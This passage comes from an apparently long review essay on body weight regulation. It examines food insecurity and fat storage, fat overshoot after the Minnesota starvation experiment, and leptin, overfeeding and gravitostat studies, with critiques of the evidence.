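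W = a + βI + X

Here β is the effect of food insecurity. Subtracting the first measurement from the second gives:

change in W = β × (change in I) + change in X

The fixed characteristics cancel out, so differences in genes or childhood no longer affect the comparison if their effects stay constant. Boden and McLeod recommend studies of this kind. But changes in other causes remain a problem. For example, someone who loses a job may become both food-insecure and less active.

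Nettle and colleagues could include only seven longitudinal studies, several of them about pregnancy. These seven found associations between food insecurity and weight about as strong as the other studies did, but estimated them much less precisely. Most measured changes in weight but not in food insecurity. The only study Nettle and colleagues knew of that measured both changes, by Whitaker and Sarin in 2007, found no association between them in urban women with preschool children.

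Bateson and Pepper reply that such studies have little power to detect an effect because they have to measure food insecurity at least twice, which adds error. Suppose that 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects real differences between people, and that people's true food insecurity at two surveys has a correlation of 0.8. Then only about 44% of the variation in changes in the score reflects real changes, so the estimated effect would shrink to about 44% of its true size, compared with 80% in a single survey. Whitaker and Sarin's result is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but this reply does not provide evidence for it.

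Bateson and colleagues cite another longitudinal study, of preschool children whose households became food-insecure. The girls gained weight relative to their height without eating more, while the boys ate less without losing weight. Both results could reflect the increased efficiency the researchers found in starlings. If so, looking only at weight would miss a response in males. But it is difficult to measure how much people eat at home, so the similarity to starlings may be misleading.

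### Is cheap food a simpler explanation?

People with little money may gain weight because energy-rich food is often cheap. *From pantry to physiology*, a review of how food insecurity affects the body, lists this as one of several causes, along with stress and a cycle of going hungry and then overeating. None of these causes requires an evolved response to uncertainty.

Bateson and Pepper reply that both explanations can be true, because a preference for energy-rich food could be how people store fat when their food supply is uncertain. On its own, this reply makes the insurance hypothesis hard to test, since almost any diet that led to weight gain would fit it. A better test would look at which foods people choose when money is not a constraint.

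In one study, American adults stayed in a research centre for three days and ate whatever they liked from vending machines. Food-insecure participants ate about 700 kcal a day more than the others and chose a diet higher in carbohydrate and fat. Price cannot directly explain the difference, though habit might. In three other experiments, women who watched a video about food shortages caused by climate change showed a stronger preference for energy-rich foods. These experiments are better evidence of causation because they randomly assigned people to watch the video, but they measured preferences immediately afterwards, not weight.

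At home, food-insecure women in rich countries generally report eating no more calories than other women, and sometimes fewer. Heavier people tend to under-report what they eat, so these figures may be too low. Alternatively, food-insecure people may want to eat more but be able to only when food is free. A clearer difference is that the time between their meals varies more.

A series of trials tested the effect of irregular meals directly. For two weeks at a time, women ate either six meals every day or a number that varied from three to nine, with the same average number of meals and the same total energy. On the irregular schedule, they used less energy to digest and process their food. They did not gain a significant amount of weight, but two weeks may have been too short to tell. If daily energy use fell by 100 kJ, for example, a person would store only about 47 g of fat in two weeks.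 If nothing else changed, the gain would reach about 1.2 kg in a year, although it would gradually slow because a heavier body uses more energy.

Bateson and Pepper conclude from these trials that variable meals are enough to cause weight gain. The results don't fully support this, since nobody has shown that the change lasts. The participants also knew their schedules in advance, so the trials tested the effect of irregular meals but not of uncertainty. The animal experiments are a stronger answer to the cheap-food explanation, because the animals gained weight on an unchanged diet. They show that weight gain doesn't require a change in diet, though in people such a change may still be the main cause.

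### Men, children and poorer countries

The insurance hypothesis should apply to men as well as women. Nettle and colleagues tried three changes to their model to explain why the association appears only in women. They raised the level of fat below which an individual is in danger, made the danger increase more gradually, and changed the holding cost. The first two made individuals fatter but no more responsive to food insecurity. Only a higher holding cost made them leaner and less responsive, as men seem to be. Nettle and colleagues therefore suggest that extra weight may have been a greater disadvantage for men in the past, because they travelled further and fought more.

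Nettle and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with this explanation. If the disadvantages of carrying fat were great enough to make men insensitive to food insecurity, they would also keep men extremely lean, but men's average weight has risen worldwide as steeply as women's. Something other than food insecurity must be making men heavier, and it could be affecting women too.

Measurement problems could hide an association in children. Parents usually answer the questionnaires, and their answers may not match the child's experience. Body mass index is also a poor guide to fat in a growing child, and a shortage of food can slow growth. Nettle and colleagues still regard the weak result as a challenge to the hypothesis.

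In poorer countries, people may be unable to eat enough between shortages to become fat. This matches the simulations in which animals limited to small meals often stayed well below their targets. In Trinidad and Tobago, food-insecure adolescents were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight, as they might if their target were higher. The evidence from poorer countries is also limited, since they contributed only 92 of the 301 associations, while the United States alone contributed 178.

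If this explanation is right, the association should appear as cheap, energy-rich food becomes common. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* gives some support for this, reporting that severe food insecurity was associated with a higher risk of obesity in an upper-middle-income country. It found no significant difference between the sexes, which makes it less certain that the association is specific to women. The study measured people only once, so poverty and reverse causation remain possible explanations.

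### An experiment that could settle the question

A randomised experiment would be much more informative than another survey. Making people food-insecure would be unethical, but researchers could make access to food more reliable for some households and compare them with others. The main difficulty is that most help for poor households also gives them more to spend, so it would be hard to separate the effect of reliable food from the effect of extra money.

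To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign low-income households that receive monthly food payments to four groups. The first would continue as before. The second would receive the same yearly total in weekly payments and could draw the next payment early if food ran out. The third would receive more money, still paid monthly, and the fourth would receive both changes. The table shows how body fat should change, compared with the first group, under three explanations.

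| Main cause of weight gain | Same money, more reliable access | More money, usual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable access to food | Less fat | Less fat only if shortages become rarer |
| Having to buy cheap, energy-rich food | Little change | Less fat if people buy different food |
| Being able to afford more food | Little change | More fat |

The experiment should last at least a year. Starlings remained more efficient for one or two weeks after their food became secure again, and people who have lived with shortages for years may take much longer to adjust. Researchers should scan participants to measure fat directly and estimate energy use with *doubly labelled water*, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen that the body loses at different rates. They could then calculate how much participants had eaten by adding the change in their stored energy to the energy they used,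 instead of relying on their memories. Including enough men and children would test whether the response is limited to women.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose more reliable payments reduced average weight by 1 kg over the year, and individual weight changes had a standard deviation of 5 kg. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the payments prevented shortages in only half the households, the average effect would fall to 0.5 kg and each group would need about 1,600 people.

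A smaller experiment could test whether uncertainty matters in addition to irregular meals. Volunteers staying in a research centre would all receive the same irregular meals, but only half would know the schedule in advance. Researchers would measure their energy use and then let them eat freely. If only the volunteers who did not know the schedule used less energy or ate more afterwards, uncertainty would be the likely cause. If both groups showed the same change relative to people on regular meals, irregular meals would be enough to cause it.

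## Why starved people regain more fat than they lost

People who have starved for months have lost most of their fat, whereas food-insecure people in rich countries seldom lose much. When starved people can eat freely again, they often end up fatter than they were before they starved. The physiologist Abdul Dulloo and his colleagues argue that this *fat overshoot* happens because people recovering from starvation also eat to restore *lean mass*, meaning everything in the body except fat, and lean mass returns more slowly. On this account, the overshoot is not a failure of control, as it would seem to be if the body were only restoring fat to a set point. Their main evidence comes from an experiment at the University of Minnesota at the end of the Second World War.

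### The Minnesota experiment

Ancel Keys, who led the experiment, wanted to measure what famine does to people and find out how best to feed them afterwards. He chose 36 men from about 400 applicants, according to *The Effects of Starvation*, a fact sheet from InsideOut Institute, an Australian centre for eating disorders. *Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945) describes them as healthy conscientious objectors aged 20 to 33, most of whom had been to college. The men lived in the laboratory and could go out only with a companion.

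| Phase | Length | Food per day | Men in later analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12 weeks | 3,150 kcal on average | 32 |
| Semi-starvation | 24 weeks | 1,755 kcal on average | 32 |
| Restricted refeeding | 12 weeks | Four different levels | 32 |
| Free eating | 8 weeks | Unlimited | 12 |

The semi-starvation diet was mainly bread, potatoes and cereals, with turnips and cabbage, chosen to resemble what people ate in European famines. Keys and colleagues set each man a target of losing 21 to 28% of his starting weight and adjusted his portions of bread and potatoes every week to keep him on course. One man left because of a urinary disorder and another for psychological reasons.

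The 34 men who completed this phase lost an average of 16.8 kg, or 24% of their weight. Keys and colleagues estimated that 6.5 kg of this was fat. But the men had retained about 6.5 kg of fluid, which hid part of the loss of other tissue. *Collateral fattening in body composition autoregulation* (Dulloo, Miles-Chan and Schutz, 2018) reports that, after correction for fluid, the men had lost about 70% of their fat and 27% of their lean mass.

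Researchers have data on weight, fat, lean mass and resting energy use for 32 men up to the end of restricted refeeding. Only 12 men stayed in the laboratory for the last eight weeks, so all the experiment's data on overeating and fat overshoot come from them.

### Recipes, utensils and hoarding

The men grew hungrier throughout the six months of semi-starvation. They talked constantly about food, farming and rural life, and some dreamed of breaking the diet and woke full of remorse. A few later rebelled against this preoccupation and became angry when others talked wishfully about food.

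Many of the men also began to read cookbooks and collect recipes and kitchen utensils (InsideOut Institute, 2022). They hoarded food more, and 40% included cooking in their plans for after the experiment, although they had shown little interest in it before. Some also started hoarding and stealing things, according to the Renfrew Center, an American eating disorder treatment provider.

Hamsters hoard more food after a fast, and the men's behaviour seems similar, except that a recipe or a saucepan cannot replace lost fat. Perhaps hunger makes anything connected with food more attractive, and the men collected what they could because they could not get more food. The collecting would then be a side effect of an unmet need rather than a separate drive to store. Hoarding that continued after the men had recovered would be better evidence of a separate drive, but the summaries do not include how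 long the hoarding itself lasted.

Most of the changes in attitudes and behaviour continued through the 12 weeks of restricted refeeding. After about five months of refeeding, most of the men reported that their eating was becoming more normal, but some took much longer. The Minnesota Daily, the university's student newspaper, reports a follow-up of 19 of the men, whose weight and eating habits remained unsettled for six months to five years. Six began binge eating after the experiment. These accounts depend partly on memory, and these 19 men may not have been typical of the rest.

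### What is missing without a comparison group

The experiment had no group of men who lived in the laboratory under the same rules but ate normally. Comparing each man with his earlier self is enough for changes as large as losing a quarter of his weight. The cause of the changes in behaviour is less certain, because confinement and constant testing might also have made the men withdrawn. Keys and colleagues reply that other volunteers had lived in the laboratory for long periods without becoming nearly as withdrawn, but that comparison was informal.

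Without a comparison group, researchers could mistake fat that animals would have gained anyway for overshoot. *Post-restriction hyperphagia and metabolic responses to short-term calorie restriction in C57BL/6 mice* (Udoh and Mitchell, 2024), for example, describes an experiment in which male mice were fed 30% less for between 5 and 30 days and then ate freely for 12 days. Three of the six restricted groups finished with more fat than they had at the start. But mice that had eaten freely throughout also increased their fat by about 24%, and the restricted mice ended up no fatter than these mice.

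Ageing probably cannot explain the Minnesota result, because the men gained several kilograms of fat within months and later lost much of the excess weight. Other changes in their lives are harder to rule out. When the restrictions ended, the men could choose richer food, and a comparison group given free access to the same food might have gained weight too.

### How much the men overshot

Jacquet, Schutz and colleagues (2020) report in *How dieting might make some fatter* that after 20 weeks of refeeding, the 12 men had 0 to 9 kg more fat than before the experiment, and 4 kg more on average. But 11 of them still had less lean mass than before, by up to 5 kg.

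When the men's average fat returned to its starting level, they were still eating far more than before the experiment. A control system that responded only to lost fat would have stopped the overeating at that point. In *Human pattern of food intake and fuel-partitioning during weight recovery after starvation* (Dulloo, 1997), the overeating appears to fade as lean mass approaches its original level. Dulloo and colleagues later wrote that it continued until lean mass had fully recovered, which goes slightly beyond the data because only one man had reached that point when the measurements stopped.

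A case study that Dulloo cites shows the same pattern over a longer period. A 59-year-old man lost weight on a ski expedition across Greenland. Two to three weeks after his return, he had regained his usual weight and fat but was still 1 kg short of his usual lean mass, and he was eating 1.5 MJ (about 360 kcal) a day more than usual. Four months after the expedition, he had 2.5 kg more fat than usual, still had not recovered all his lean mass, and was still eating an extra 1.2 MJ a day.

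### Two deficits and one way to correct them

Dulloo proposes that missing fat and missing lean mass each increase appetite. In simplified form:

extra eating = a × (missing fat) + b × (missing lean mass)

Here a and b are positive numbers, and neither deficit can fall below zero. People cannot choose to gain only lean mass. When they eat more than they use, they gain both lean mass and fat, in proportions that vary from person to person. If fat recovers first, the missing lean mass still makes them eat, and each kilogram they gain adds more fat. Dulloo and colleagues call this *collateral fattening*.

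Suppose a man loses 14 kg of lean mass and 6 kg of fat, so 70% of the lost weight is lean. He then keeps eating until he has regained all 14 kg of lean mass. The table shows how much fat he regains, depending on what share of the regained weight is lean.

| Share of regained weight that is lean | Lean mass still missing when fat is restored | Total weight regained | Fat overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
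| 70% | 0 kg | 20.0 kg | 0 kg |
| 60% | 5.0 kg | 23.3 kg | 3.3 kg |
| 50% | 8.0 kg | 28.0 kg | 8.0 kg |

If he regains the two tissues in the proportions in which he lost them, both recover together and there is no overshoot. A fairly small change in the proportions is enough to produce an overshoot like those in Minnesota. Jacquet and colleagues express the relationship as:

fat overshoot = (γ − 1) × weight lost

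γ (gamma) is the lean share of the weight lost divided by the lean share of the weight regained. In the middle row, it is 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17, and multiplying 0.17 by the 20 kg lost gives the 3.3 kg in the table. The formula assumes that the person stops gaining weight exactly when lean mass has recovered, so it describes the size of the overshoot but does not prove that missing lean mass causes it.

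The man stops regaining weight when his lean mass is restored, however much fat he has gained by then. He would gain less extra fat if excess fat also reduced his appetite. Suppose each kilogram of excess fat reduces his eating as much as a missing kilogram of fat increases it, and a kilogram of fat affects his eating twice as much as a kilogram of lean mass. In the middle row, he would then stop with only 1.4 kg of extra fat and still be 2.9 kg short of his original lean mass. At week 20, most of the men in Minnesota had more fat and less lean mass than they had originally, which fits either version.

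### Is there a signal from lean mass?

Dulloo's group reanalyzed the records of the 12 men to test the idea. *Poststarvation hyperphagia and body fat overshooting in humans* (1997) compares how much extra they ate during the eight weeks of free eating with how far their fat and lean mass had recovered beforehand. Men who had recovered less fat ate more (a correlation of −0.6), and so did men who had recovered less lean mass (−0.5). The link with lean mass remained after the researchers adjusted for fat.

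Twelve men are very few for this kind of analysis. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.5 among 12 people runs from about −0.83 to 0.10, which includes zero. Dulloo also found that three factors together explained about 80% of the differences between the men: recovery of fat, recovery of lean mass, and how far their food had fallen short during restricted refeeding. But with three factors and 12 men, a good fit can easily arise partly by chance.

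The mouse experiment provides some independent support. The restricted mice ate most on the first day of refeeding, and those that had lost more lean mass ate more that day. Lean mass predicted intake better than fat did, the opposite of the result in the men. But total weight loss explained 43% of the variation between mice, while fat and lean mass together explained only 33%, so errors in measuring the two tissues may make it hard to tell which one matters.

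Leptin could provide the signal from fat, but physiologists have not identified an equivalent for lean mass. Researchers could look for the effects of such a signal in people who lose muscle without losing fat. Dulloo and colleagues point out that less than 10 days of strict bed rest can considerably reduce a healthy young man's lean mass. They suggest that inactive people may overeat partly because of such losses. If so, people should take in more energy than they use after bed rest, even if they have lost no fat.

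### Why fat returns first

Dulloo's main explanation for the faster return of fat is that the body uses less energy while its fat is low and stores the difference as fat. *Adaptive reduction in basal metabolic rate in response to food deprivation* (1998) found that the 32 men's resting energy use, adjusted for their fat and lean mass, fell more in those who had lost more of their fat (a correlation of 0.5). The fall was unrelated to the loss of lean mass. *Autoregulation of body composition during weight recovery in human* (1996) found the same pattern after 12 weeks of refeeding.

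Dulloo estimates that the body saves 10 to 15% of its resting energy use during recovery. For a man who uses 1,400 kcal a day at rest, that is 140 to 210 kcal a day. Over 12 weeks, it would add 1.6 to 2.5 kg of fat tissue, a substantial part of the average overshoot.

The estimate depends on which tissues count as using energy. By the end of semi-starvation, the men's resting oxygen use had fallen by 39% but their lean mass by only 27%, which suggests that the remaining tissue was using less energy. But Keys and colleagues calculated that the men had lost 41% of their soft tissue, excluding fat, bone, blood and the fluid between cells. A loss that large could explain the whole fall in oxygen use.

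Animal experiments provide better evidence because they include a comparison group. Dulloo and Lucien Girardier fed animals recovering from food restriction the same amount as unrestricted animals of the same weight. Both groups gained protein at the same rate, but the recovering animals gained fat two to three times as fast and used 10 to 15% less energy.

Other processes could delay the recovery of lean mass. The body can make only a limited amount of muscle in a day, so if someone eats a great deal, more of the surplus becomes fat. Inactivity can slow muscle growth, and so can a diet short of protein, zinc or vitamin A. Age may matter too. Dulloo and colleagues cite a study of women aged about 60 who had dieted and then regained at least 2 kg. They recovered more than two-thirds of the lost fat but only a quarter of the lost lean mass.

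### Why leaner men overshot more

Among the 12 men, those who started with less fat overshot their original fat level by more. All of them lost a similar share of their weight, but a lean man has less fat to lose, so more of his loss has to come from lean mass. He also loses a larger share of his fat. In Dulloo's account, these larger deficits in lean mass and fat make him overeat more.

Jacquet and colleagues fitted an equation to the men's results:

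fat overshoot = 0.92 × e^(−0.11 × B) × weight lost

B is the percentage of body weight that was fat at the start. The table shows the overshoot it predicts.

| Initial body fat | After losing 20 kg | After losing 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 15% | 3.5 kg | 0.9 kg |
| 20% | 2.0 kg | 0.5 kg |
| 30% | 0.7 kg | 0.2 kg |

Part of this pattern could be an artefact. If the researchers underestimated a man's initial fat by 1 kg, he would appear leaner than he was, and his overshoot would appear 1 kg larger. Such errors would make leaner men seem to overshoot more even if initial fat made no difference.

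The result can be checked against two studies of US Army Rangers, who lost about 12% of their weight during eight weeks of training with little food or sleep. About five weeks after the training, they had 4 to 5 kg more fat than before it. Dulloo and colleagues report that these averages fall close to the curve relating overshoot to initial fat in the Minnesota men. But the Rangers had lost only about half as large a share of their weight as the Minnesota men, so the equation implies that at the same initial fat they should have overshot by about half as much. Jacquet and colleagues nevertheless report that their model's predictions were very close to the observed values. The Rangers had also stopped intense training, which may have increased their fat for reasons unrelated to hunger.

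### Other explanations of the overshoot

Kevin Hall, who builds mathematical models of human metabolism, proposed a simpler cause. The men ate more fat when they could choose their own food, and his model suggests that this change could explain why their body fat recovered before their lean mass. It also predicts that they would return to their original body composition after more than a year on their old diet and activity level.

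Jacquet and colleagues object that fat had already recovered faster than lean mass during restricted refeeding, when the men ate less dietary fat than in the control phase, so the later diet was probably not the only cause. Sources disagree on whether the men were also eating less in total during those weeks. Dulloo writes that even the best-fed group stayed below its original intake. But the InsideOut Institute gives the highest level as 3,200 kcal a day and adds that Keys raised every group's food by 800 kcal, which would have taken the best-fed men well above their original 3,150 kcal.

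The memory of hunger might also make people overeat, whatever their body composition. Men who had received less food during restricted refeeding ate more afterwards. Dulloo's group found that the links with fat and lean mass remained after adjusting for this, but with only 12 men, the adjustment cannot separate the causes very well.

Alternatively, the insurance hypothesis suggests that months of starvation might raise the set point for fat, because they are strong evidence that food is insecure. The men would then have overeaten until they reached the higher level, even if their lean mass had recovered early. If Dulloo is right, restoring lean mass sooner should reduce both the overeating and the overshoot. Udoh and Mitchell cite an experiment in which mice gained less fat when they recovered on a high-protein diet. This fits Dulloo's account, but protein can also reduce appetite directly.

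### Short fasts and long starvation

The men in Minnesota clearly overate, although researchers who study hoarding in Siberian hamsters sometimes compare the hamsters with people on the grounds that neither eats much more after going without food. The difference is most likely due to the size of the deficit. At normal levels of activity, a person uses about 4,800 kcal during a two-day fast. That is the energy in about 0.7 kg of fat tissue, and glycogen supplies part of it. The men in Minnesota had lost about ten times as much fat, along with more than a quarter of their lean mass. If overeating is proportional to the deficit, the response to a short fast would be small and easy to miss among normal daily variation.

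An experiment at Kiel in Germany fits this explanation. In *Metabolic adaptation to caloric restriction and subsequent refeeding* (2015), Manfred Müller and his colleagues studied 32 men without obesity who ate less for three weeks and then ate more again. Dulloo and colleagues report that the men lost only about 6% of their fat and did not regain fat faster than lean mass. They infer that fat loss has to pass a threshold before the body starts to save energy in response. The result does not require a threshold, though one is possible. If the saving is proportional to the fat lost, it would have been less than a tenth as large as in Minnesota, and a study of 32 men might be too small to detect it.

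Differences in body fat may also help explain why hamsters eat so little extra after a fast. Captive Siberian hamsters are almost half fat, so they can probably survive a 56-hour fast without losing much lean mass. The mice in Udoh and Mitchell's experiment were only about 15% fat, and they overate even after mild food restriction. If losing lean mass makes animals eat more, lean animals should overeat more than fat ones, although hamsters and mice also differ in many other ways.

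Access to a place to store food may matter as well. In the experiment on Brandt's voles, fasted animals ate more than usual only if they could not hoard. Men living in a laboratory also had little opportunity to store food. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people living at home also regained more weight than they had lost. During the war, Swiss researchers monitored about 700 people whose food was rationed. Dulloo calculated from a published graph that their weight rose to about 6.5 kg above its original level after rationing ended.

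Complete fasts may cause some overshoot too. Dulloo lists a 1907 study by Francis Benedict in which five people ended up 2.7 kg heavier than before they fasted. That figure is for body weight, not fat, so part of the gain may be water.

### Whether the extra fat builds up

The overshoot in Minnesota seems to have been temporary. InsideOut Institute reports that the men reached an average of about 10% above their original weight. Their weight then fell gradually over the next six months and was approaching its original level by the end of the follow-up. This decline is difficult to explain if starvation had permanently raised their set point for fat. It makes more sense if the excess was a by-product of restoring lean mass, or if the men came to regard their food as secure again.

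Repeated dieting could still make people steadily fatter if they started each diet before losing the fat from the last overshoot. Jacquet and colleagues simulated a 70 kg person with 10% body fat who loses and regains 5 kg ten times. If γ stays the same in every cycle, the person gains about 1.5 kg of fat each time, or 15 kg in all, and would keep gaining at that rate with more cycles. If γ falls as the person gets fatter, the equation gives a total gain of about 8.7 kg. The gain per cycle shrinks to about 0.5 kg by the tenth cycle but never reaches zero.

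Both simulations assume that the extra fat stays between diets, which did not happen in Minnesota. Long-term surveys give some support to the idea that dieting leads to weight gain. In a Finnish study that Jacquet and colleagues cite, people of normal weight who had tried to lose weight were twice as likely as others to gain more than 10 kg over the next 6 to 15 years, but there was no such difference among people who were already overweight. However, people who gain weight easily may also be more likely to diet. Udoh and Mitchell cite an experiment that avoids this problem, using the same strain of mice as their own. Mice that went through repeated cycles of food restriction and refeeding ended up no fatter than mice that had eaten freely throughout.

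## Whether the body resists gaining fat as it resists losing it

The starved men in Minnesota overate until they had more fat than before they were starved, but took months to lose the excess. Perhaps the body corrects a loss of fat more strongly than a gain. If it did not correct gains at all, people and animals could keep getting fatter whenever food was easy to get.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose tempting food makes a person eat P more energy each day than they need at their normal weight. Each extra kilogram of fat raises their daily energy use by e and reduces their daily eating by u. They stop gaining when these two effects cancel the temptation:

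excess fat = P / (e + u)

The table uses invented values of 0.5 MJ (about 120 kcal) a day for P and 0.1 MJ for e, with the earlier figure of 30 MJ per kilogram of fat tissue. The last column shows how long the person would take to lose half the excess if the temptation ended.

| Reduction in daily eating per kg of excess fat (u) | Excess fat when gain stops | Time to lose half of it |
|---|---|---|
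| None | 5 kg | 208 days |
| 0.1 MJ | 2.5 kg | 104 days |
| 0.9 MJ | 0.5 kg | 21 days |

The gain stops even in the first row, as in the settling point model. But if the person's appetite rose as fast as their energy use and did not respond to surplus fat, they would gain about 6 kg a year with no limit.

### Falling and rising leptin

Mice that cannot make the hormone leptin become severely obese, so physiologists first thought that leptin's main role was to prevent obesity. Ahima and Flier (2026) argue in *Leptin* that its role in signalling starvation may be more important.

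In 1996, researchers withheld food from mice for two days and gave some of them leptin to stop its level from falling. In the untreated mice, thyroid and sex hormones fell, a stress hormone rose, and females stopped ovulating. Leptin prevented or greatly weakened these changes, and it also reduced overeating after the fast.

Leptin has similar effects in people who have lost weight. When researchers gave it for five weeks to people who weighed 10% less than usual, their thyroid hormones recovered and their energy use rose. Leptin levels can also fall much faster than body fat. *Secretion Patterns of Leptin* describes 21 obese women whose leptin fell by an average of 66% in the first week of fasting. They could not have lost nearly that share of their fat in a week, so the fall must partly reflect how little they were eating.

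Raising leptin has much less effect than lowering it. A few people are born unable to make leptin, and treating them with it reduces their hunger, weight and fat. But most obese people already have high leptin. Ahima and Flier list seven randomised trials of leptin in people with common obesity. Six found no significant effect on weight, and the other found only a mild reduction.

This *leptin resistance* is only partial. People with common obesity are much less fat than people who lack a working leptin receptor, and they usually remain fertile. In *Diet-Induced Obese Mice Retain Endogenous Leptin Action* (2015), Ottaway, Mahbod and colleagues gave obese mice a drug that blocks the receptor. According to Ahima and Flier, the mice ate more and gained weight, so their own leptin must still have been limiting both.

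Ahima and Flier suggest that weak sensitivity to high leptin evolved because it let animals store energy when food was briefly abundant. This is plausible, but a weak response to leptin does not show that the body responds weakly to fat, since it could detect fat through another signal.

### Does high leptin cause leptin resistance?

In one experiment, researchers gave mice that could not make leptin enough of it by infusion to bring their leptin level and weight to normal. They then fed these mice and ordinary mice a high-fat diet, which lasted 20 weeks according to *Effects of chronic leptin infusion on subsequent body weight and composition*. Both groups became about equally obese. The ordinary mice became resistant to leptin, but the infused mice, whose leptin had not risen, still responded strongly to an extra dose. High leptin therefore seems necessary for leptin resistance in mice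 on this diet.

More recent experiments have lowered leptin in mice that were already obese. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues used an antibody to remove part of it, which restored the brain's sensitivity to leptin and slowed weight gain. Although leptin suppresses appetite, removing some of it can help if sensitivity rises enough to more than make up for the loss. For example, if doubling leptin cuts sensitivity to a third, the signal that the brain receives falls by a third, and returning leptin to its original level restores the signal.

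The infusion experiment is evidence against a runaway process in which sensitivity to leptin falls so steeply that gaining fat weakens satiety and leads to further gain. The mice whose leptin could not rise did not stay leaner than the others, as they should have if high leptin were a major cause of obesity.

*A cellular and molecular basis of leptin resistance* (Tan, Hedbacker and colleagues, 2025) traced leptin resistance to brain cells called *POMC neurons*, which reduce appetite when leptin activates them. In mice on a high-fat diet, an enzyme called *mTOR*, which responds to nutrients, was unusually active in the hypothalamus. Mice given the mTOR-blocking drug rapamycin for 10 weeks lost 28% of their weight, while untreated mice gained 4%. The drug did not reduce eating in mice that lacked leptin or its receptor, which suggests that it works by restoring the response to leptin. Genetically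 increasing mTOR activity in POMC neurons was enough to cause leptin resistance.

Tan and colleagues suspected that persistently high leptin activates mTOR but had not yet tested this. There is good evidence that high leptin contributes to leptin resistance in mice, but its importance in human obesity is unknown. Rapamycin impairs blood glucose control, so it would be a risky treatment for obesity.

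### Overfeeding people

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ethan Sims and his colleagues asked volunteers in a Vermont prison to overeat for months, aiming to raise their weight by 20 to 25%. Many of the men found this difficult and had to eat far more than usual. After the overfeeding ended, most returned close to their original weight.

In an experiment published in 1990, Claude Bouchard and his colleagues fed 12 pairs of young male identical twins an extra 1,000 kcal a day, six days a week, for a total of 84 overfeeding days. The men gained 8.1 kg on average, but individual gains ranged from 4.3 to 13.3 kg. Weight gain varied about three times as much between pairs as within them, which suggests that genes affect how much of a surplus people store. The 84,000 kcal surplus would have been enough for about 11.7 kg of fat tissue, so the average man did not store all of it. He would have used some of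 the rest to digest the extra food and to maintain and move a heavier body.

Rudolph Leibel, Michael Rosenbaum and Jules Hirsch reported in 1995 how energy use changes when people hold their weight at a new level. They studied 18 obese people and 23 who had never been obese. The table shows the average change in daily energy use per kilogram of lean mass.

| Group | 10% or more below usual weight | 10% above usual weight |
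|---|---|---|
| Never obese | 6 kcal lower | 9 kcal higher |
| Obese | 8 kcal lower | 8 kcal higher |

A person with 55 kg of lean mass who had never been obese would use about 330 kcal a day less after losing weight and about 500 kcal a day more after gaining it. On these figures, changes in energy use oppose a gain at least as strongly as a loss, so if the body resists loss more than gain, the difference must come mainly from appetite.

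None of these experiments measures the control of appetite well. The twins had to eat what the researchers gave them, so their differences show how people store a surplus but not how strongly they would resist eating one. The prisoners were free to overeat afterwards but had good reasons to want to lose the weight. Their return to normal might also have been partly passive, as in the first row of the calculation above, although that would be slow.

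### Overfeeding mice by tube

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by putting food directly into an animal's stomach and recording what else it chooses to eat. Lund, Ranea-Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*, fed male mice this way for 14 days. The liquid food supplied 50% more energy than a lean mouse needed, and control mice received the same volume of water.

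| | Lean mice | Obese mice |
|---|---|---|
| Food freely available | Ordinary chow | High-fat diet |
| Average weight gain | 28% (8 g) | 18% (8 g) |
| Voluntary eating stopped | By day 5 | Almost completely by day 10 |
| Return to starting weight | Within 7 days | In 6 days |

The mice refused food that was always available and kept eating less for days after the tube feeding ended. The obese mice did so even though their food was rich and tasty. This response is much stronger than the leptin trials would suggest.

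However, the obese mice returned to their obese weight, not to that of lean mice, so they had a limit, but a higher one. Diet appears to be part of the reason. When Tan and colleagues moved obese mice from a high-fat diet to ordinary chow, their average weight fell from 61 g to 48 g and levelled off by the fourth week. Mice that had eaten only chow weighed 35 g. The change of diet therefore removed about half of the excess weight, and the rest remained, at least for the length of the experiment.

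Rapid overfeeding by tube may also trigger a response that gaining a few grams over several months would not, so these results do not show that mice resist slow gains equally well.

### A signal other than leptin

In Lund and colleagues' experiment, leptin returned to normal after three or four days, but the mice took about a week to start eating normally again. This suggests that another signal was suppressing their appetite, although the earlier high leptin might have had lasting effects.

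A 2018 experiment by Ravussin and colleagues showed more directly that mice don't need rising leptin to eat less after being overfed. They overfed mice while holding leptin at a normal level. Flier and Ahima report in *Leptin physiology and pathophysiology* that these mice afterwards reduced their eating as much as obese mice whose leptin was high.

Researchers have not identified the signal that makes animals eat less after overfeeding. Lund and colleagues tested FGF21, a hormone whose level was more than nine times as high in overfed mice as in controls. But mice that could not make it still returned to their starting weight in about seven days. Mice without the melanocortin 4 receptor, through which leptin reduces appetite, also ate less after overfeeding, though they lost the weight more slowly. An injection of legumain, a protein that increased in the blood of overfed mice, reduced eating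 in obese mice for a day. Researchers do not yet know whether the amount the body makes has the same effect.

The body may also sense its own weight. In rodents, adding weight to the body reduces fat, and some experiments suggest that cells in the leg bones detect the load. The proposed control system is called the *gravitostat*, and it does not depend on leptin. Researchers in Gothenburg tested it in two trials with mildly obese people, who wore a vest weighing either 11% or 1% of their body weight for eight hours a day. The table shows the effect of the heavy vest compared with the light one.

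| | 2020 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| People who finished | 69 | 58 |
| Body weight | 1.37% lower | 0.21% lower (not significant) |
| Fat | 4.04% lower | 2.60% lower |
| Lean mass | No significant change | 1.40% higher |

The 2020 trial, *Increased weight loading reduces body weight and body fat in obese subjects*, supported the idea. *Increased weight-load improves body composition by reducing fat mass and waist circumference*, a 2025 trial by Bellman, Westerterp and colleagues, did not find the expected effect on weight, its main outcome. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.92% to a gain of 0.50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.37% loss in the 2020 trial.

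If the body kept its average load constant over the day, the heavy vest should eventually have reduced weight by about 3.3%. Both trials may have been too short to show this. But in the 2025 trial, fat fell mainly in the parts of the body that carried the load and not in the arms. Bellman and colleagues interpret this as a local adaptation, which is different from a system that controls total weight by changing appetite.

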